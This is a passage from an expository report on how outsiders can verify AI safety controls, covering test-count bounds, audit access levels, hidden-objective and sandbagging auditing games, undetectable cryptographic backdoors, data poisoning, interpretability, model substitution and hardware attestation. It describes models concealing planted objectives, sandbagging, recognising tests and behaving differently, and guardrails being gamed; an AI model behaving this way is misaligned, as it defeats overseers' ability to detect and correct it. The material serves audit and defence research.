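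A language model also multiplies and adds numbers, but its weights don't correspond to anything a person could name. The model turns the message into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through many layers, each of which combines them using its own weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models spread information widely across neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than 600 years, and the reader would find no written rule for when the model blocks a message.

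Even with faster computers, there would still be no exact standard to check the weights against. The solver could answer the question about Cedar because "more than $100" has a precise meaning. The matching question for the classifier is whether any fraudulent message scores below the threshold, but nobody has a formula for "fraudulent", which is why the shop trained a classifier in the first place.

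### What a clean run of tests shows

Someone with the weights can at least run the classifier on any message, as often as they like. If they try 3,000 messages and the classifier gets every one right, its true failure rate may be zero or just too low to show up in that many tests.

If the classifier fails on a share p of messages, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty is the one for which

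(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This formula gives the limit of one in 20,000 for the 60,000 clean cases that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A service that handles ten million requests could have up to 10,000 failures without contradicting that result. The testers would need three million clean tests to lower that to ten failures. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

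These figures apply only to the kind of message in the test. In the shop's example week, one message in 20 was attempted fraud, so 3,000 ordinary messages would include about 150 frauds. If the classifier caught them all, the shop could say only that it misses fewer than 2% of frauds (3/150). The tests also have to be independent. If somebody wrote 100 fraudulent stories and had a language model reword each one 30 times, the classifier would probably treat most versions of a story alike. Those 3,000 tests might provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would put the limit near 3%.

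### When the bound lapses

The formula holds only if real messages resemble the test messages, and fraudsters' messages don't. If the classifier wrongly passes one message in a million, 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the flaw, just as they would miss the leftover $7,777 rule. But a fraudster who finds such a message can send it every day, making the failure rate for that customer 100%.

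*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that has an outside company train its loan classifier. The bank can easily check its accuracy on a sample of ordinary applications, but this check will miss wrong decisions on very rare ones. Hiring people to attack the classifier produces applications more like a fraudster's, but the bank can't treat 500 attempts by one person as independent tests.

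The bound also no longer holds if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that can help check for this by turning activations into English. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that the model had recognised the test, although its written output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations.

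These percentages are rough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test, and it recommends using the measure only to compare settings. A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But if a trained refusal did depend on whether the request looked like a test, 3,000 clean tests would reveal very little about how it behaves with customers. This is probably a bigger worry for a large model's refusals than for a small classifier, because the large model may have a long conversation full of clues, while the classifier receives one message at a time.

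### The argument that query access is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for giving auditors more than query access. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor with only query access has to guess which ones matter, and so tends to miss failures outside the usual test sets. Explanations of a model's decisions are also often unreliable when they are based only on its outputs.

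Casper and colleagues also point out that query access doesn't let an auditor examine a system's parts separately. An auditor who finds that the shop's agent rejects 99% of fraudulent claims can't predict the effect of raising the classifier's threshold to please honest customers, because the model's trained refusals may account for much of that figure.

Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But it has some merit for learned safeguards, because a neural network's source code contains very little of what determines its behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Query results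 reflect how the system behaves in practice, and the method works on any model. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who never proposed doing without queries.

Full access lets an auditor trace a model's internal activity. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question, but not the answer, into English. Ordinary testing would have revealed the fault, but not where to look for its cause.

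An auditor who has the weights can also search for failures more systematically, by calculating which small changes to an input would move the score towards a failure. Casper and colleagues expect this to be more efficient and reliable than searching by queries alone, although Nasr and colleagues had poor results with such methods on language models.

Auditors who can change a model's weights can also retrain it. A few extra rounds of training can bring out an ability or behaviour that the model has but doesn't normally show. Other auditors can try this only if the maker offers retraining as a service.

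Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to what lies beyond a model's weights: its training data, documentation and the maker's own test results. An auditor can use them to trace a problem to the examples that caused it. People who download gpt-oss-safeguard don't get its training examples, so they lack this evidence.

### What access bought auditors in experiments

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic published the best-known such experiment in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to exploit errors in its reward model, the automated judge that scores answers during training. Its training data included invented research documents listing 52 supposed biases of such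 judges, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this.

Four teams investigated, and three found the hidden aim. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the successes to having access to the weights and training data, and notes that the team that could only query the model through an API failed. People usually cite this result in favour of full access. But only one team was limited to queries, so its failure may partly reflect skill or luck, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

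Later work on the same model suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier study in which AI agents audited the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often label. The agents could succeed if the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, but failed if it didn't. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching for incriminating text.

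Anthropic then tried its activation-describing tool with agents that had no access to the training data. Agents with the tool found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. Among agents that could search the training data, those limited to the early text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search everything. The agents with full access mostly looked in the later stages of training, where they expected to find the problem.

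Testing tools on a single planted aim can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, ending each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

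The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It had a second model write many varied prompts and returned all the answers. Tools that read or changed the internals helped with some models, particularly those that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with chat alone.

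One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one model that had it, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that needed only inputs and outputs, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in one with chat alone. The sparse autoencoder's advantage over chat is therefore a weaker argument for opening the weights than it first appears.

Information an auditor doesn't need can easily distract them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool that altered a model's activations to make it more honest often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the auditing agent wasted time on them. A human expert, or one of the much stronger models now available, might handle such evidence better.

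The UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors can detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were not but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, and wrongly labelled all three non-sandbagging models as sandbagging.

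The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, and the team ended up classifying only two of the five models correctly. Retraining was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were doing it. Five models and one team of auditors are too few for the scores to mean much, but the reason for the false positives would apply to other audits.

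Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only query the model missed its planted loyalty to a politician unless they already knew which politician it favoured. Screening the training data flagged the examples responsible.

### The value of access depends on the question

Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a program the auditor could use to analyse the results. Seeing inside the classifier hardly helped with one task, measuring whether it treats two groups differently. That measurement compares two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs. Someone checking whether the shop's classifier delays customers of one nationality more often than others may need only query access and a few thousand suitable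 messages.

They got a different result when they trained programs to recognise lies by language models. The table shows the programs' scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.9 means that if one lie and one honest reply are picked at random, the program rates the lie as more suspicious 90% of the time.

| What the auditor can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
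| Outputs only | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Outputs and the last internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and the internal activity from one layer of the model did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity. Adding more layers helped very little, so a company could have given auditors most of the benefit without sharing the whole model.

These figures are for the kind of lie the programs had trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score was 0.99 for familiar lies and 0.67 for new kinds, and for some new kinds more access made the programs worse. An auditor could accurately report 0.99 to the shop, but the test may not resemble the shop's problem.

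Casper and colleagues were right that some questions are impossible or nearly impossible to answer with query access alone. Later experiments give less support to the idea that more access reliably produces a better audit. Reading a model's internals has helped auditors in some cases and misled them in others. The clearest gains in finding planted behaviour have come from access to training data, which developers usually withhold even when they publish the weights.

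### Backdoors that no inspection can find

So far the auditors have examined models whose makers did not use cryptography against them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest maker can sometimes use cryptography to defeat every practical inspection, including one with full access to the model.

Their *backdoor* consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The company that trained the bank's loan classifier could then sell approvals to people the bank would have turned down. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from one trained honestly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

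The theorem covers every training method when inspectors can only query the model. It assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ, so the backdoored one would do as well as the honest one on any number of tests. Someone with the weights might notice this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide its mechanism.

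Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger but much narrower result for inspectors with full access. It concerns Random Fourier Features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training sets only the last. The maker can follow the agreed method on the agreed data and plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can detect this backdoor, even with the architecture, all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers also rely on such problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

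If the assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can find every backdoor in every kind of model. The paper's summary goes further and calls detecting backdoors in classifiers "impossible", which could mislead a reader who skips the theorems. The theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but an inspector may still catch a badly made one. They also concern a maker who sets out to deceive, so they do not directly apply to an honest maker's accidental flaws. The full-access theorem does not cover modern language models, which have many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor in that theorem would survive further training.

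They also discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A customer could demand proof that the maker ran the training correctly, provided someone trustworthy supplied the random numbers. This would make training much more expensive and wouldn't help if the customer also relied on the maker's expertise to choose the method. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the classifier's answers, which cancels the effect of small changes to the input. But a maker who knew how much noise to expect could design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

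An outsider who slips bad examples into a model's training data is in a weaker position than the model's maker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on such examples. To install a backdoor this way, an attacker needs the model to learn from the examples which inputs should trigger it. A defender with full access and an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same thing, so a trigger too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

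Kaneko's defender, however, needs labelled examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't provide. Together, the two results mean that who trained the classifier matters a good deal to the shop. Full access gives the shop some hope of working out what a saboteur put in the data, but no guarantee against tampering by the company that did the training.

### Interpretability as evidence

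Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from its internal activity. The best argument for using their methods for assurance is that they have already found things in commercial models that the outputs didn't reveal, such as signs that Claude recognized a test without saying so. The methods also led researchers to the cause of the Russian answers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that even a partial insight can rule out some explanations of a failure and guide a repair.

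Researchers can also check some of these findings by experiment. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, descriptions of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's activity. About half the time, the new line ended in a rhyme that fit the edited plan. That success rate is modest, but a description unrelated to the model's workings would be very unlikely to produce it.

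In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of an earlier Claude model, the researchers hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would reveal whether a model that looks safe in training will stay safe in use. Features they had found using text alone also responded to images, so such tools may keep working in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers warn against inferring too much from this.

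The case against starts from the difference between finding a fault and finding none. If a tool points to faulty training data, someone can go and look. A clean report is worth only as much as the tool's chance of catching a fault that is there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a tool that finds such aims 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance is still 8.6%:

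(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

With a tool that succeeds 58% of the time, like the best one in AuditBench, it would fall to about 4.5%. Repeating the audit would help if each attempt had an independent chance of success, but ten attempts may well miss the same thing for the same reason.

Even those catch rates may be too high, because they come from behaviours that researchers planted. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The interpretability tools' success still varied greatly with the method. They often did worse when the quirk came from a realistic version of the model's normal training, and much worse when the model had learned it from another model's answers. An auditor who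 doesn't know how a real fault arose therefore doesn't know which catch rate to use.

The tools can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic's descriptions of activations sometimes mention details that appear nowhere in the text the model was processing. A reader can catch these errors by checking the text, but can't check statements about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

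Reviews of the field are cautious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, not as a guarantee on its own. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that researchers have traced refusals to particular directions or layers in some model families, but says this doesn't establish that a model is safe overall.

Supporters will find it hardest to explain the results on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses from language models and measured how often each one recurred after a change to the prompt. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change would make a difference. Three tools that read activations didn't improve its predictions, though all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. The tools' output usually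 included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified the first as the cause of the second.

This test was about predicting the effects of edits, not finding hidden aims, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent alter the model's activity, one of the main things full access allows. Still, their own method of explaining behaviour needed only queries. One model had misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two variables were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

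## Whether the control inspected is the control that runs

Suppose the shop publishes its refund rule and its fraud classifier, and outsiders examine and approve of both. A customer whose message the shop has just held still can't tell whether the shop runs the published versions, or whether its software applied them to this message. Studying the public copies only helps the customer judge whether the controls are good, as readers of Grok's public prompts found out in 2025.

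### Safeguards that may not have been active

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude gave such an answer about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones.

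Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the test through its API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. This is plausible, at least for one safeguard. According to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), Anthropic says that Claude searches the web for current information and shows a banner directing voters to TurboVote, an outside information service. A program that calls the API would presumably never display the banner. But the non-profit said it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable. If so, the safeguards may have been missing in both places, or they may have been running on the website and made little difference to accuracy. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see which safeguards ran on each question.

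Testers like APIs because they can use them to send thousands of identical questions automatically. A similar election test in 2024 also used APIs, and AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) noted that people don't use chatbots in exactly this way. A careful test can therefore produce accurate error rates for a product whose controls differ from those in the version voters use on their phones.

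NPR also asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of names within two or three messages. The trained refusal evidently did run here, since each conversation began with one, but it wasn't a very good control.

### Detecting a substituted model

A shop that rents its classifier from a hosting company has the customer's problem too, since it may pay for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and receive the smaller one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of *model substitution* in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The provider secretly serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises, such as a *quantised* copy, whose weights have been rounded to save memory.

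Most of the methods Cai and colleagues tried couldn't detect quantisation. Earlier researchers had trained programs to recognise different models by their writing style, with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used such programs to tell a model from its quantised copy, the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Exam scores hardly helped either, since one large Llama model scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Asking a model what it is usually reveals only its family, and a provider can change even that answer. A statistical comparison of outputs worked somewhat better on large models, but became useless when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute model. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

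The most informative software check used log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. But the tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and the provider can stop supplying the log probabilities.

Newer tests are better at detecting when one model has been substituted for another. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because different models tend to pick different options. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source. For the four advertised models in their cost analysis, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit. However, their main benchmark compared different models with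 each other rather than a model with its quantised copy. Changed settings can also trigger a false alarm, and a dishonest host that recognises the questions can still evade the test.

Some unofficial sellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where it comes from, and found 187 academic papers that had used them. They audited three of the services closely. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed an identity check. Harmfulness scores ranged from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a safety study run through such a service may describe a model the researchers didn't mean to test. These results cover cheap, mostly anonymous resellers and don't show that official providers do the same.

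Even a perfect test of model identity would miss much of what matters about safety controls. For example, a chatbot would give the same favourite number whether or not a fraud classifier was screening its messages. To find out whether the shop's published classifier is running, a tester would have to send both messages that the public copy holds and similar ones it lets through, then check whether the live system does the same. If it did so for all of 100 messages, that would be good evidence about those messages, but weaker evidence about how the system will behave next week or with customers the shop treats differently.

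### How attestation works

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users works reliably against a determined provider, and that the most robust answer is special hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a computer that protects a running program even from the machine's owner. It can also issue a signed attestation of exactly which program ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to prove that a safety control processed a response. In the shop's case, it would work like this:

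1. The shop publishes a program that contains the safety control. Anyone can calculate the program's *hash*, a short string that changes unpredictably if even one character of the program changes.
2. The hardware loads the program into the trusted execution environment and calculates the hash itself.
3. The shop then loads its own agent, including its secret prompt. The hash doesn't cover the agent, so the shop can keep it private.
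4. The customer sends a message. The program runs the agent, applies the control to what goes in and out, and produces a response.
5. The program hashes the message and the response together. The hardware signs a document containing this hash and the hash of the program.
6. The customer's software checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate. It then calculates both hashes independently and compares them with those in the document.

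If the program's hash matches, the shop ran the published control. If the hash of the message and response also matches, that control processed this particular request. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a further check. The person requesting the attestation supplies a fresh random number for the hardware to include in it, so that an operator can't pass off an old attestation as new.

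None of these checks shows whether the control is good. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision."

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built their system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon Web Services' trusted execution environment. They tried two controls, which they call guardrails. One was Llama Guard 3, an open classifier for unsafe content. The other was Loki, an open-source tool that picks out factual claims in a response and checks them by searching the web.

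The researchers then simulated cheating by a developer. They altered a line of the control's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the response shown to the user 100 times. The checks detected every alteration. This is expected if the cryptography works and the code has no mistakes, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed.

The protection made everything slower, by between a quarter and two fifths:

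| Task | Ordinary server | With Proof-of-Guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to the same messages | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response to the same questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation took about another tenth of a second, and checking it took five thousandths of a second. Someone chatting with a shop would barely notice the delay. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not. The server cost more mainly because the enclave has to hold the control and everything it depends on in memory, which requires a larger machine.

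The attested classifier, Llama Guard 3, was not very accurate, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content. For every 100 unsafe messages, it would catch 54 and wrongly flag about 38 safe ones. A customer with valid proof that the classifier had examined a message would still have only slightly better than even odds that it would have caught a problem. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety.

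The proof also covers only part of the system. Llama Guard and the agent's main model both ran on outside companies' servers, which the program reached through APIs. The attestation covered the code that sent the messages and handled the replies, but not the classifier's weights. If the company hosting Llama Guard had substituted a cheaper classifier, the proof would still have been valid. In the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed document covered the agent's response but not the user's question, so a dishonest developer could presumably attach a genuine "No" to a question that nobody had asked.

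Jin and colleagues also point out that the agent enters the environment after the hardware has calculated the program's hash. If the agent can run its own commands there, it might get around the control. They suggest accepting prompts but not executable code from the developer. The shop's store-credit tool, which bypassed Cedar, posed a similar risk.

### A public control and a dishonest developer

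Customers can compare hashes only if the control is public, which means the shop can study it too. The shop could then practise on the control, as a fraudster could on the released classifier discussed earlier. If it wanted to mislead customers, it could keep adjusting its agent until the misleading answers passed, then send each one with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent adjusted in this way to give false advice. Customers who took the proof to mean that an answer was safe would be worse off than if they had never seen it.

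Their remedy is for users to demand proof only of controls that researchers have tested and generally consider best practice. That would rule out weak controls and let customers rely on researchers' judgment, since most couldn't judge a classifier themselves. But Nasr and colleagues broke most of the respected defences they attacked, so a good reputation among researchers doesn't guarantee much resistance to a developer with unlimited attempts.

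The problem is much less serious for policy code, because studying a $100 limit doesn't reveal a way around it. The Cedar engine and its rules are also small enough to run entirely inside the environment, without calling a third party's classifier. Attestation therefore fits policy code better than learned safeguards. A customer can read the rule, check that it ran and work out what it permits, although the shop could still give it a false owner or amount.

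### Proving a test result for a secret model

Companies can use attestation to prove something about a control they won't publish. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can prove a model's test score without showing anyone the model. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test. Each checks what software is running in a trusted execution environment before sending its part there. The environment runs the test, signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log.

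When the company later offers the model to customers, it loads the model into another trusted execution environment, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each customer receives an attestation linking the response they got to the audited model and its score. The company never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model to answer them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

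Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The prototype ran at about two tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs these models. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this appears to be the figure for an ordinary processor without the protected environment. By their prices, the protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. The protected environment accounts for a factor of about 2.2, and the rest comes from not using a GPU.

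Newer hardware removes most of this slowdown. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an Nvidia GPU with built-in protection, handling 64 requests at a time, total output fell by less than 3%. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal performance on its current GPUs. It also says that up to eight protected GPUs can work together, enough to run far larger models than the prototype's. These are Nvidia's own figures, but they agree with the independent test.

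A weakness of Attestable Audits is that a company may audit a quantised copy and deploy the full model. The environment can prove that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantised model answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, though their rates of toxic output were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. An attested score can also mislead for the same reasons as any other score, such as the model recognising that it is being tested.

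Bicakci proposes a similar arrangement for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. Applicants who knew the scoring rules could write for the model instead of doing better science, so the agency keeps the rules secret. An auditor can still check that the agency used the same approved rules and the unaltered application each time. The shop could do this with its secret limit of three claims a month. It would publish a hash of the limit, show the number only to an auditor, and attest that every customer faced the same one. The hash would have to include a long random number, because otherwise anyone could discover the limit by hashing one, two, three and so on until they found a match. The customer would know that the shop hadn't invented a stricter limit for them, but would have to take the auditor's word that the limit was reasonable.

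### What large providers offer

Few people who use AI can check an attestation today. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026. None of the four offered attested answers through its API, although Google and Amazon rent out the necessary hardware. Ansari concludes that the obstacle is companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

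Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure. Bicakci describes it as running a language model in a trusted execution environment under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that some other services let a customer check the software before sending a prompt, but only for the models they host.

The largest developers have started to address this problem. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a few companies were testing Private Inference, which processes requests inside protected hardware. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch. Earlier that month, Anthropic described FlashProve, a system still in development that would let users confirm which model produced a response.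 According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), the company would commit to a model in advance and then supply a cryptographic proof with each answer. Proofs of this kind can rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker's signature, but so far they have been much too slow for large language models.

Private Inference protects business customers' data and FlashProve verifies the model's identity, so neither product is mainly about safety controls. A customer could know which model had answered and still not know whether a classifier had screened the question. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells protected computing, has proposed an open standard called TRACE that would also record which policies a system enforced and which tools an agent used. That would be more useful to the shop's customers, provided the shop also published the policies. If it didn't,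 a signed hash would show them only that the shop was still running the same unknown program.

### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the company running the control with trust in several other parties, most importantly the hardware maker. Nvidia, for example, builds a signing key into each GPU at the factory, and every attestation from that GPU depends on the key staying secret. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's cloud, so their users must trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and to protect the signing keys.

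Such keys have leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret used for attestation from one generation of AMD processors. Someone with a stolen key could sign a false statement about any program. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a valid signature looks the same whether or not an attacker has taken the key.

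Researchers also demonstrated attacks in 2025 that require physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres resist these better. The value of an attestation therefore depends on where the server is. The shop's staff probably can't get near a server rented from a large cloud company, but they have physical access to one kept in a back room, and they are the people whose claims the attestation is supposed to verify.

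Running the same audit on hardware from two makers would help, because a cheat would have to defeat both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this but note that a flaw in either maker's hardware could expose the secret model.

The customer also relies on the tools that turned the published source code into the program that the hardware measured. A rigged compiler of the kind Thompson described would tamper with the program at this step. Someone also has to perform the check. In the Telegram demonstration, the agent followed its financial advice with a short summary that included the line "tee_verified: true", which any chatbot can write. The evidence is in the full signed document, which is several thousand characters long. The user has to request it with a special command and then run it through separate software.

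## Whether private inspection can make a closed control trustworthy

Very few of the shop's customers will ever check a signed document or read a Cedar rule. They are more likely to rely on the shop's controls the way they rely on lifts, payroll software and prescription drugs, without examining them. Hall and colleagues call the arrangements behind this reliance "public trust mechanisms", and give certification in civil engineering and extensive testing in biomedicine as examples. They use the idea to argue for more openness among experts. But a lift inspector doesn't publish the lift's blueprints, and a company could reasonably ask why it should publish the design of its safety controls.

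### Proof without disclosure

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a computer's decisions are fair. They were writing about decisions such as which tax returns to audit or which air passengers to search, where full disclosure could help the people the system is meant to catch.

Disclosing source code isn't enough, because most people can't read it and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. People the system picks out can still wonder whether it applied the published rule to them. These are good reasons to disclose more than source code, but weaker reasons to reject openness in general. A short Cedar policy can support proofs, and a classifier's weights, training data and error rates are more informative than its source code.

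On this view, disclosure isn't necessary because a company can design a system to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that it decided every case under the same rules, fixed in advance. One tool for this is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Once the shop had published a hash of its secret limit on monthly claims, it could prove to each customer that its decision followed from that limit and the customer's number of claims. The customer wouldn't need an auditor or a hardware maker to vouch for the decision.

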